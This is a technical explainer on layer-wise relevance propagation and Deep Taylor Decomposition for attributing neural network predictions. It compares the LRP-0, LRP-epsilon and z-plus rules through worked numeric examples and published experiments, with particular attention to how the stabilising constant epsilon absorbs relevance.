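# Layer-wise relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition in deep networks: vanishing relevance and the stabilising constant epsilon

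## How relevance propagation explains a prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual predictions of a neural network. It starts from the score the network computed for one output, such as the class "rooster", and passes this score backward layer by layer until every input has a share of it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, where the inputs are pixels. LRP is now used beyond images as well. For example, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) recommends it for checking which variables a network relies on when it predicts a physical system. Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) is a related mathematical framework that derives rules for the backward pass from Taylor expansions, which approximate a function around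 a chosen point.

The share that an input receives is its relevance. The relevances of all inputs for one prediction, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap, with red for inputs that raise the score and blue for those that lower it. They use it mainly to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues describe a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. Standard performance measures rarely expose this kind of fault, but a heatmap shows it as a bright patch on the tag.

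### From weights to shares

The predictions of a linear model are easy to explain. The model multiplies each input x_i by a fixed weight w_i and adds up the products, usually with a constant bias. The product x_i w_i is an obvious candidate for the relevance of input i, because the products add up to the output (apart from the bias), depend on the particular input being explained, and have signs that distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it.

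Relevance measures how much an input contributed to the output, which depends on the input's value as well as its weight. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to C in the first investment and $10 in the second. These weights form the gradient of C, the list of derivatives that measure how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the resulting $115,000, despite its smaller weight.

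A neural network stacks many weighted sums on top of one another. Its units, the neurons, stand in layers, and each neuron j takes the outputs x_i of the layer below and computes

z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j

where b_j is its bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation, and each term z_ij = x_i w_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j. The neuron then applies an activation function to z_j and hands on the result. The most common choice in the networks discussed here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z_j), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Since each ReLU is on for some inputs and off for others, the network as a whole is not linear, and no single list of weights can supply the shares. VGG-16, a standard image classifier, has 16 layers and 138 million weights.

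LRP gets around this by dividing up the score one layer at a time. Its basic rule, LRP-0, is

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance that neuron j has received from the layer above. Each neuron j passes R_j down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, and each neuron i adds up the relevance it receives. At the output layer, the output being explained starts with its score as relevance, and all other outputs start with zero. For classifiers, this is normally the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

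The fractions z_ij / z_j for a given j sum to one, so the relevances in every layer add up to the explained score. This property is called conservation. A bias counts as an extra input with constant value 1 and takes its own share, so in networks with biases the shares of the real inputs alone may not add up to the score. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) expresses conservation by writing the fractions for a layer as a matrix, with a column for each upper neuron, in which every column sums to one. The individual entries can still be negative or much larger than one.

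A rule can conserve relevance and still explain a prediction poorly. Bach and colleagues define LRP by a set of constraints that many different rules satisfy, and their example of one such rule conserves relevance but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction. That would be absurd for most classification problems, since no input could count as evidence against the class. LRP-0 allows for such evidence, because a neuron whose contribution has the opposite sign to the sum z_j receives relevance of the opposite sign to R_j. Bach and colleagues also note that the LRP-0 formula needs adapting when its denominator is zero.

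### A network small enough to work by hand

An example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, one linear output and no biases. The first hidden neuron computes h_1 = max(0, x_1 − x_2), the second computes h_2 = max(0, x_1 + 2x_2), and the output is f = 3h_1 + h_2. The input is x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 1.

In the forward pass, the pre-activations are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 2 = 4. Both are positive, so h_1 = 1 and h_2 = 4, and the output is f = 3 + 4 = 7.

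The backward pass starts with a relevance of 7 at the output. The contributions of the hidden neurons to the output are 3 and 4, so h_1 receives 3/7 of the relevance, which is 3, and h_2 receives 4/7, which is 4. Each of them then divides its relevance between the inputs:

| | Through h_1 | Through h_2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | (2/1) × 3 = 6 | (2/4) × 4 = 2 | 8 |
| x_2 | (−1/1) × 3 = −3 | (2/4) × 4 = 2 | −1 |
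| Sum | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The relevances add up to 8 − 1 = 7, the output. Input x_1 receives more than 100 percent of the output, and x_2 receives a small negative share because its negative contribution through h_1 is larger than its positive contribution through h_2. Both results are normal when a sum includes positive and negative contributions.

### Gradient×Input, and why it gives the same answer

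Gradient×Input is a much simpler attribution method, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. In the small network both hidden neurons are on, so near this input f = 3(x_1 − x_2) + (x_1 + 2x_2) = 4x_1 − x_2. The gradient is (4, −1), and multiplying by the inputs (2, 1) gives 8 and −1, the same relevances as LRP-0.

The agreement holds for every ReLU network, whatever its depth, provided that the biases are part of the denominators. Suppose that in some layer each neuron's relevance equals its output times the derivative of f with respect to that output: R_j = x_j g_j, with g_j = ∂f/∂x_j. This is true at the top, where the relevance is f itself and the derivative is 1. For the layer below, LRP-0 gives

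R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / z_j) · x_j g_j

If neuron j is on, its output x_j equals its pre-activation z_j, so the two cancel and leave x_i w_ij g_j. If neuron j is off, its output is zero, so it passes on no relevance, and the gradient through it is also zero. Therefore R_i is x_i times the sum of w_ij g_j over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is ∂f/∂x_i. The same step applies to each lower layer, down to the inputs.

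Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found this cancellation by writing out two consecutive layers, where the denominator between them drops out. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved it layer by layer, including for max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several values. Ancona and colleagues then proved that, for any activation function f, LRP with a negligible stabilising constant equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the derivative of f at each neuron. For a ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the earlier result follows as a special case.

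The equivalence does not hold for the sigmoid and softplus functions. They are not zero at z = 0, so the ratio f(z)/z in the general version grows without limit as z approaches zero. In networks with these activations, Ancona and colleagues found that the method failed to produce meaningful maps and concentrated the relevance on a few features. In ReLU networks the ratio cannot exceed 1. A tiny denominator still produces very large fractions, but the relevance they multiply is proportionally tiny.

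For example, when the input to the small network changes to x_1 = 1.01, x_2 = 1, the pre-activation of h_1 becomes 0.01, and the fractions of relevance it passes down are 101 and −100. But the relevance of h_1 is only 0.03, so the inputs receive 3.03 and −3 through it. Adding the shares that come through h_2 gives final relevances of 4.04 and −1, which remain small despite the large fractions and sum to the output, 3.04.

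If x_1 falls a little further, to 0.99, the first hidden neuron switches off and the output falls slightly, to 2.99. But the relevances of x_1 and x_2 become 0.99 and 2, so the relevance of x_2 has gone from −1 to 2 even though x_2 has not changed.

### Why the equivalence is a worry

This jump is a property of the gradient. A ReLU network divides the input space into linear regions. The gradient is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the border between two regions, although the output stays continuous. In a deep network with many neurons, the borders can lie very close together, and the gradients on either side of them become less correlated as the depth grows.

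In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how strongly the gradients at two different inputs correlate in fully connected ReLU networks with random initial weights. Their analysis assumes that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both. Half of the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other. The share of active paths that the two inputs have in common therefore halves with each layer, and the correlation falls as 1/2^L over L layers, reaching about one in 17 million at 24 layers. They also plotted gradients along a line of 256 closely spaced inputs. The gradient of a 24-layer network looked like white noise, while that of a network with one hidden layer varied more smoothly and resembled Brownian motion.

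Two qualifications matter for LRP. First, the result holds at initialisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Second, shattering is much weaker in residual networks, whose skip connections add each layer's input to its output. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, the correlation in these networks falls only as 1/√L.

Still, trained networks show the symptom too. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that all the gradient-based methods they tested, including LRP, often got the sign of the attributions wrong and produced maps with high-frequency noise. The most direct measurement for LRP-0 comes from *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026), which also proves that the LRP-0 map jumps where a ReLU switches, whereas the map from a rule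 that uses only positive contributions stays continuous there. On a trained VGG-16, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 moved the LRP-0 map by 1.5 percent and the maps of the other rules by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. A shift of 1.5 percent would hardly alter what a person sees in a heatmap, but it is at least thirteen times as large as the shift under any other rule.

Kindermans and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the equivalence. For a given input, a ReLU network computes exactly the linear function that its gradient describes, so LRP-0 is a valid decomposition of what the network does. On this view, a noisy map accurately describes a jagged function. They object instead to the assumption that every part of the input is informative. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise to the images. The LRP-0 maps were crisp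 without noise and degraded as the noise increased. The crispness was partly due to the black background, which has the value zero and so cannot receive relevance. Much of the disagreement about LRP rules is over whether an explanation should follow the function this closely or smooth over its local irregularities. Samek and colleagues favour smoothing and would reserve LRP-0 for simple functions such as the topmost layers of an image classifier.

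### The dispute

Plain LRP divides by pre-activations that can be close to zero. The usual remedy, LRP-epsilon, adds a small constant to the denominator. It works by discarding some relevance at every layer, so in a deep network little of the score may reach the inputs. Supporters of Deep Taylor Decomposition (DTD) offer a more principled alternative. Its best-known rule, the z-plus rule, counts only positive contributions, so nothing cancels in the denominator. The rule is justified by a Taylor expansion at each neuron around a suitable root point, usually one where the neuron's relevance is zero. DTD and LRP overlap, however. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, present DTD as the theoretical justification of LRP, and Samek and colleagues derive LRP-0 and LRP-epsilon from the same framework by choosing other reference points. In ReLU networks, the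 z-plus rule is also a special case of a rule that Bach and colleagues had already proposed in 2015. A claim that "DTD" beats "LRP" therefore has no definite meaning unless the two rules are specified.

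## The case for a stabilising constant

LRP-epsilon changes LRP-0 in one place, the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j

Bach and colleagues proposed adding a constant, epsilon (ε), to the denominator of the fractions z_ij / z_j because these fractions have no upper limit. When the pre-activation z_j is very small, the relevance that neuron j sends to a single input can be arbitrarily large. The constant takes the sign of z_j, or a positive sign if z_j is zero, so adding it always moves the denominator away from zero. The absolute value of the denominator is then at least ε, so no fraction can exceed |z_ij| / ε.

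As the previous section showed, when a neuron in a ReLU network has a pre-activation near zero, its tiny relevance offsets its large fractions. That leaves the case 0/0, which a constant of one billionth is enough to prevent. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, write that the constant serves both to prevent divisions by zero and to reduce the effect of weak and noisy contributions. The second purpose needs a much larger constant, one that is not negligible beside typical pre-activations, and a constant that large removes a noticeable amount of relevance.

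### How much relevance a neuron passes on

To see how much, add up the fractions that one neuron hands to its inputs. Without a bias, the contributions z_ij add up to z_j, so the fractions add up to

z_j / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) = |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε)

Without a bias, a neuron whose pre-activation is the same size as epsilon passes on half of its relevance, and the rest is lost from the explanation. The neuron passes on 91 percent if its pre-activation is ten times epsilon and 9 percent if it is a tenth of epsilon. For a neuron with a bias and a positive pre-activation, Bach and colleagues give the lost fraction as (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε). The bias and epsilon therefore absorb relevance together, and a negative bias can offset epsilon. They also note that a very large epsilon absorbs all the relevance. The losses compound from layer to layer, so the total loss depends on the network's depth.

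Descriptions of LRP often overlook that LRP-epsilon does not conserve relevance by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists LRP-epsilon among the common rules yet describes LRP as conserving relevance by construction. That description is true of LRP-0 once the biases receive their shares of the relevance.

A neuron whose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 has a pre-activation of 0.01. The table shows the relevance each input receives, as a multiple of the neuron's relevance. The last column is for a second neuron, whose two inputs contribute 1 each.

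| Epsilon | Input contributing 3 | Input contributing −2.99 | Passed on by this neuron | Passed on by the second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | −299 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 150 | −149.5 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 27.3 | −27.2 | 9.1% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 2.97 | −2.96 | 1.0% | 66.7% |

An epsilon of 1 removes a third of the second neuron's relevance and nearly all of the first's. Because this damping is uneven, epsilon can change the ranking of the inputs as well as the scale of the map. If the network's output is the sum of these two neurons, their relevances are 0.01 and 2. Under LRP-0, the input contributing 3 to the first neuron receives 300 × 0.01 = 3, and each input of the second neuron receives 1. With an epsilon of 0.1 at this layer, they receive 0.27 and 0.95. The order reverses once epsilon exceeds about 0.02.

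The change in ranking matters more to someone reading a heatmap than the change in scale, which usually isn't visible. Bach and colleagues, for example, divide a map by its largest absolute value before colouring it, so the map would look the same if every input had lost 90 percent of its relevance. Even an enormous epsilon would still produce a visible heatmap, because all the denominators would be nearly equal and the common factor 1/ε would cancel in the division. To find out how much of the score reached the inputs, one has to add up the relevances before dividing.

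### Absorption as a noise filter

Defenders of a sizeable epsilon argue that giving up exact conservation is reasonable because the map is clearer without the relevance that epsilon removes. Samek and colleagues describe the constant as absorbing relevance where the contributions to a neuron are weak or contradictory. It drives the relevance of neurons with a weak net contribution towards zero, which makes the map sparser. They class LRP-epsilon among the rules that deliberately dissipate relevance to improve the explanation's signal-to-noise ratio. In their experience, the rule works well in the fully connected layers near the output and in the topmost convolutional layers. They attribute its gain in stability over LRP-0 to a root point that lies closer to the input.

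In ReLU networks, LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input because terms cancel. Under LRP-epsilon the cancellation is incomplete, and each active neuron multiplies the gradient by z_j / (z_j + ε). *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) writes LRP-epsilon in this form, as the input times a modified gradient. It presents a method that uses attribution maps during training to make classifiers rely less on image backgrounds, and reports that LRP-epsilon maps worked better for this purpose than LRP-0 maps, which are noisy in deep networks.

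The modified gradient also removes the jumps that LRP-0 produces at the borders between linear regions. When a neuron switches on, the factor z_j / (z_j + ε) rises smoothly from 0 instead of jumping to 1, and it reaches one half when z_j equals epsilon. The LRP-epsilon map is therefore continuous for any positive epsilon in a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs. If epsilon is one billionth, however, the rise is so steep that it is effectively a jump.

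In the small network from the previous section, the LRP-0 relevance of x_2 jumped from −1 to 2 when x_1 fell from 1.01 to 0.99. With an epsilon of 0.1 in the step from the hidden neurons to the inputs, it rises only from 1.66 to 1.94 for the same change. The drawback is small, since the relevances at x_1 = 1.01 add up to 2.92, about 4 percent short of the output, 3.04.

It is less clear whether the filter removes only noise. We can test this on the neuron with contributions 3 and −2.99 by deleting each input and seeing how the neuron's output of 0.01 changes. We again assume that the neuron feeds directly into the network's output with a weight of 1.

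Deleting the positive input lowers the output only from 0.01 to 0. LRP-0 assigns this input a relevance of 3, which greatly overstates its effect, while LRP-epsilon with an epsilon of 0.1 assigns it 0.27, which is closer. Deleting the negative input raises the output from 0.01 to 3. The LRP-0 relevance of −2.99 matches this input's effect exactly, while the LRP-epsilon relevance of −0.27 greatly understates it.

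A neuron can be almost inactive because all its inputs are weak, or because one strong input cancels another. Epsilon damps the neuron's relevance equally in both cases, since the damping depends only on the sum of the contributions. The argument that epsilon should absorb relevance when contributions are weak or contradictory is therefore convincing for weak contributions but only partly right for contradictory ones, because the suppressing input may be important to the prediction.

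Epsilon must also be large enough to have a filtering effect. Kohlbrenner and colleagues report that applying LRP-epsilon to a whole ReLU network gives maps highly similar to Gradient×Input. This works well in shallow networks, but in deeper ones the maps are overly complex, which they attribute to shattered gradients. The best practice they describe uses LRP-epsilon with epsilon far below 1, or LRP-0, in the fully connected layers and other rules in the convolutional layers.

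*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) provides similar evidence. Its experiments used grids of images from different classes and measured how much of the attribution fell on the image of the class being explained. They varied gamma, the extra weight that LRP-gamma gives to positive contributions. LRP-epsilon is the case where gamma is 0. Attributions localised the class poorly for values of gamma up to 0.01, particularly when relevance was propagated to the input layer. A small epsilon evidently does not clean up the maps of deep convolutional networks, but these experiments do not show whether a larger one would.

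### How people choose epsilon

The values of epsilon in published experiments and code range from one billionth to 100. Part of this spread reflects differences in scale, because the effect of an absolute epsilon depends on the size of the pre-activations. For example, if all the weights and biases of one ReLU layer are multiplied by ten and the weights of the next layer are divided by ten, the network still computes the same function. But the pre-activations in the first of these layers are now ten times as large, so an epsilon of 0.1 has the effect there that 0.01 had before.

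Two networks with identical outputs can therefore have different LRP-epsilon maps. This violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should receive the same explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes this property to LRP's standard rules on specific families of architectures, but an absolute epsilon breaks it even under a simple change of scale.

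One remedy is to scale epsilon with the size of the activations in each layer. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a guide to implementing LRP, sets epsilon to a fixed multiple of the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations. The multiple is 0.1 for one layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and 0.25 for the middle layers of VGG-16. In the layers that use LRP-0 or LRP-gamma, the code adds only one billionth, to prevent division by zero.

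With a setting of 0.25, a neuron whose pre-activation equals the root mean square passes on 80 percent of its relevance, and a neuron at a tenth of that level passes on 29 percent. With 0.1, the figures are 91 and 50 percent. Even these small settings therefore filter relevance substantially. In the digit example, the code takes the root mean square over twelve images at once, so the map for one digit depends slightly on which other digits are in the batch.

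*Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for Zennit, a Python library that implements LRP, shows three settings for epsilon without recommending one: an absolute value of one millionth in the fully connected layer of a residual network, an absolute 0.1 in a version of VGG, and 0.1 scaled by the norm of the values to which it is added. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), which proposes a different rule, argues against LRP-epsilon and related rules because their parameters depend on the set of images and need a human expert to adjust them. Its own experiments used epsilons of 0.01 and 0.001 on images similar to handwritten digits.

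Implementations also differ over the sign of epsilon. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) gives epsilon the sign of z_j in its formula, but the code printed beside it always adds a positive epsilon. This is harmless in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because a neuron with a negative pre-activation has an output of zero and no relevance to pass on. But the output neuron's score can be negative. If the score is −0.05 and the code adds 0.1, the denominator becomes +0.05 and every share has the wrong sign. If the score is −0.1, the denominator becomes zero, which the constant is meant to prevent.

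Negative outputs are common in regression, where a network predicts a quantity instead of a class. The formula in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, a study from August 2026, also adds a positive epsilon without a sign. The study's test case is Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations derived from a model of convection. The researchers trained a network with three hidden ReLU layers, of 128, 64 and 64 neurons, to predict the system's state 0.25 time units ahead. They then applied LRP-epsilon with an epsilon of 0.1 at every layer. They call this value "relatively large" and say that it damps neurons with small pre-activations and redistributes relevance more smoothly.

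The maps nevertheless stayed close to Gradient×Input, with a correlation of 0.95 across 500 states and all nine pairs of inputs and outputs, or 0.90 when the researchers ignored the signs. An epsilon of 0.1 therefore left the overall pattern largely intact in this network. The correlations do not measure how much relevance was lost, because shrinking all the values by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. The researchers tested only one value of epsilon, so their results do not show how sensitive the maps are to the choice.

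### Experiments that vary epsilon

Few experiments vary epsilon and measure the consequences. The most informative is still an early one from *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), which compared epsilons of 0.01, 1 and 100 on 5,000 images from ImageNet and 5,000 from MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs. Its test, pixel flipping, replaces an image's pixels with random colours, starting with those the relevance map ranks highest, and tracks how the class score falls. A smaller area under the curve of this score means that the map better identified the pixels the network depended on.

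The networks contained local renormalisation layers, which rescale each neuron's output according to the activity of its neighbours. The researchers tried both ignoring these layers in the backward pass and approximating them with a Taylor expansion. An epsilon of 1 scored best on both datasets under both treatments, with an area about 12 to 21 points smaller than that for 0.01. An epsilon of 100 came last of the three values when they used the Taylor expansion and second when they ignored the layers. Some entries in the published tables of differences disagree with each other, so the order of the settings is more reliable than the size of the gaps.

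This is the best available evidence for epsilon as a filter. Raising it from 0.01 to 1 improved the ranking of the pixels, so the relevance it absorbed was, on balance, misleading. Raising it to 100 made the ranking worse again, which Binder and colleagues interpret as large values smoothing out small contributions. LRP-alpha-beta, tested with beta set to 1 and to 0, ranked below all three values of epsilon, and beta 0, which corresponds to the z-plus rule, came last. The experiment did not include LRP-0, and because epsilon was not scaled to the size of the activations, the best value of 1 may not carry over to a network whose activations differ in size.

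A more recent experiment gives epsilon less credit. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, tuned epsilon separately for each layer of VGG-16, using an evolutionary search on 64 ImageNet images. They compared the result with LRP-0 on three measures:

| Measure | LRP-0 | Tuned LRP-epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Sensitivity to small random changes in the input (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.85 |
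| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.086 | 0.058 |

Faithfulness here is the correlation between the relevance of a set of pixels and the change in the network's output when those pixels are masked. The first two rows fit the defenders' account, since the maps became sparser and more stable. The third row does not, because the sparser maps were no better at predicting the change in output.

The third row warrants caution. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, yet they report 1.46 for a tuned version of LRP-alpha-beta, so the numbers must measure something other than the printed formula. LRP-0 is also the same as LRP-epsilon with epsilon set to zero, so a successful search for faithfulness that could bring epsilon close to zero should have scored about as well as LRP-0. The lower score may therefore reflect the limits of the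 search more than a fault in the rule.

Larger tuning studies have concentrated on other parameters. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) evaluated 2,592 configurations of LRP, combining six values of gamma for each of four groups of layers, with and without first restructuring the network. The search did not include epsilon.

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares LRP-epsilon at a single setting with rules that favour positive contributions, using test graphs where the nodes carrying the signal (the true nodes) were known. When the signal followed a structured pattern, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma always ranked a true node first and placed about 93 to 98 percent of the relevance on true nodes. The z-plus rule and LRP-alpha-beta ranked a true node first in only 60 to 64 percent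 of cases and placed 55 to 67 percent of the relevance on true nodes. When the signal was very sparse, all the rules did badly, ranking a true node first in about 27 to 33 percent of cases.

These large differences in favour of LRP-epsilon may have little to do with epsilon. Unlike the z-plus rule, LRP-epsilon also lets negative contributions offset positive ones, and LRP-0 does the same without absorbing any relevance. Because the comparison leaves out LRP-0, the results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the constant and how much from keeping the negative contributions.

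## The case for Deep Taylor Decomposition

Bach and colleagues found their propagation rules largely by trial, because more than one rule satisfies conservation. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to give the choice a theoretical basis in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* by deriving rules from Taylor expansions. *Pattern Recognition* published the work in 2017. All five authors had also worked on the original LRP paper.

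### Expanding the whole network at once

The first-order Taylor expansion of a network's score f around a reference point x̃ is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + higher-order terms

If x̃ is a root point, f(x̃) is zero and the score is the sum of one first-order term per input and the higher-order terms. Each first-order term can serve as the relevance of its input. This term is the sensitivity of the score to that input, multiplied by the difference between the input and its value at the root point. Most higher-order terms involve several inputs, so there is no obvious way to divide them among those inputs.

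Montavon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a building. A good root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged, so that the score for "building" drops to zero. The two images then differ only in the building's pixels, so only those pixels can receive relevance.

Finding such an image for a real network is hard. The natural candidate is the root nearest to the input, but finding it takes an iterative search that evaluates the network and its gradient at every step. This search is generally not convex, so it may also fail. Even when it succeeds, the higher-order terms remain unassigned, so the relevances need not add up to the score. Samek and colleagues add that an image has many reachable roots, but few are meaningful. A root even slightly unlike real images can make the network behave erratically, and the gradient there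 suffers from shattering.

In ReLU networks without biases, the input multiplied by a tiny positive number is an easy reference point for the Taylor expansion. The score there is close to zero and the point is in the same linear region as the input, so the expansion has no higher-order terms. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) show in their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that the resulting relevances are those of Gradient×Input, and therefore also those of LRP-0. Samek and colleagues object that this reference point usually lies far from the input, which they think causes spurious negative relevance.

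### One expansion per neuron

DTD replaces the single large expansion with many small ones. It treats the relevance R_j of one neuron as a function of the outputs x_i in the layer below, and expands that function. To do so, it assumes that R_j is the neuron's output times a positive factor c_j:

R_j = x_j c_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j) · c_j

If c_j is constant, the relevance R_j = x_j c_j is itself a ReLU neuron, with weights w_ij c_j and bias b_j c_j. Montavon and colleagues begin with a network whose output is the unweighted sum of its hidden neurons. In that network R_j equals x_j, so c_j is exactly 1.

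The roots of a single neuron are easy to find. Starting from the actual values x_i, one picks a search direction v_i and moves along it:

x̃_i = x_i − t · v_i

As t grows, the pre-activation falls by t times Σ_i v_i w_ij. It reaches zero, and so does the relevance, when

t = z_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

One must check that this point lies within the range of values that the inputs can take. If it does, the last step is to insert it into the first-order terms. The derivative of R_j with respect to x_i is w_ij c_j, and the distance moved is t · v_i. Since z_j c_j equals R_j for an active neuron, their product is

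R_i←j = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j) · R_j

where R_i←j is the relevance that neuron j sends to neuron i. An inactive neuron has no relevance to send.

The derivative of a ReLU jumps at the root. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) avoids the jump by expanding at a point an infinitesimal distance from the root, on the same side as the input. The neuron is linear between that point and the input, so the expansion has no higher-order terms.

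The fractions in this formula sum to one for any direction, so every direction that leads to a valid root gives a rule that conserves relevance. The bias shifts the root but does not appear in the fractions, and only the direction is left to choose.

### Deriving the z-plus rule

The z-plus rule is for layers whose inputs cannot be negative, which includes every layer that receives the outputs of ReLUs. Montavon and colleagues also require the bias b_j to be zero or negative.

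The search for a root follows the direction v_i = x_i where the weight w_ij is positive and v_i = 0 elsewhere. This shrinks all excitatory inputs by the same proportion and leaves the inhibitory ones unchanged. If the excitatory inputs reached zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias would remain and the neuron would be off, so a root must lie along this path. Every point on the path is admissible because no input becomes negative.

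Inserting this direction into the general formula leaves x_i w_ij for positive weights and zero for negative ones. Writing w_ij⁺ for the positive part of the weight and z_ij⁺ for x_i w_ij⁺, and adding up what neuron i receives from all upper neurons, gives the rule:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij⁺ / Σ_i' z_i'j⁺) · R_j

For the neuron with contributions 3 and −2.99, the search finds a root by lowering the positive contribution from 3 to 2.99, a change of a third of one percent. The positive input receives all of the neuron's relevance and the negative input none. The table repeats the earlier example, in which the network's output is the sum of this neuron and a second one with two contributions of 1.

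| | LRP-0 | LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.1 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input contributing 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Input contributing −2.99 | −2.99 | −0.27 | 0 |
| Each input contributing 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sum over all four inputs | 2.01 | 1.91 | 2.01 |

The z-plus rule damps the nearly cancelled neuron even more strongly than LRP-epsilon does, but it conserves total relevance. The relevance of the positive input now exactly matches the effect of deleting it. However, z-plus assigns no relevance to inhibitory inputs, however much they matter, so the negative input, whose role LRP-epsilon understated, receives none.

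### Why the rule needs no epsilon

Every term in the denominator of the z-plus rule is zero or positive, so the terms cannot cancel and make it small. Each input therefore receives a fraction of the neuron's relevance between 0 and 1, whereas under LRP-0 one input can receive 300 times the neuron's relevance and another −299 times.

The denominator can still be zero when no input makes a positive contribution. If the bias is non-positive, the neuron is then inactive and has no relevance to pass on. The proof by Montavon and colleagues treats this case separately and leaves it out of the sum. A computer would still evaluate 0/0, so code needs either a check or a tiny constant, and the 2017 tutorial allows for small stabilising terms "when necessary". The constant can be as small as the arithmetic permits because it isn't needed to filter anything.

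Positive biases break this argument, and ordinary trained networks have them. Take a neuron with a bias of 0.5 and a single contribution of −0.2. It is active, with a pre-activation of 0.3, but its positive contributions sum to zero, so the z-plus rule would divide nonzero relevance by zero. Montavon and colleagues handle this by adding max(0, b_j) to the denominator, which treats a positive bias as one more input. In the example, the bias then takes all the relevance, and the shares of the actual inputs no longer add up to the score. The z-plus rule replaces epsilon completely only in networks whose biases are zero or negative. In other networks, the biases can absorb relevance much as epsilon does, although the user doesn't have to choose how much.

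When the condition on the biases holds, relevance is conserved because the fractions sum to one. It also stays non-negative, because each step multiplies a non-negative relevance by a non-negative fraction. Montavon and colleagues call a map with both properties consistent. If the score is zero, a consistent map must be zero everywhere, whereas a map that allows negative values could contain large positive and negative relevances that cancel.

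A consistent map can still be a poor explanation. For example, a map that gives the entire score to the first pixel is consistent. Requiring positivity also assumes that no input to the network counts as evidence against the detected object. The framework starts from scores that are zero or positive, so it does not cover regression networks with negative outputs.

In the small network from the first section, with inputs 2 and 1 and an output of 7, z-plus gives the inputs relevances of 5 and 2, compared with 8 and −1 under LRP-0. It also removes the jump that LRP-0 produced when x_1 fell from 1.01 to 0.99. Under z-plus, the relevance of x_2 is 2 on both sides, and that of x_1 moves only from 1.04 to 0.99. Unlike LRP-epsilon, z-plus does this without losing any of the score.

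### Rules for the input layer

Pixel values and other raw inputs can be negative, so the first layer of a network needs a different search direction. Montavon and colleagues derive two rules for this layer.

If the inputs can take any real value, the search can move directly to the nearest root. The pre-activation changes fastest along the neuron's weight vector, so the search direction is v_i = w_ij. This gives the w-squared rule, under which the neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their squared weights, regardless of the input values. The relevance map still differs between images, but only because the relevance passed down from the layer above differs.

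Each pixel has a smallest possible value l_i and a largest possible value h_i, and the bounded rule assumes that l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i. Its search moves each pixel towards l_i if the weight is positive and towards h_i if the weight is negative, which is the most effective way to switch the neuron off within the allowed range.

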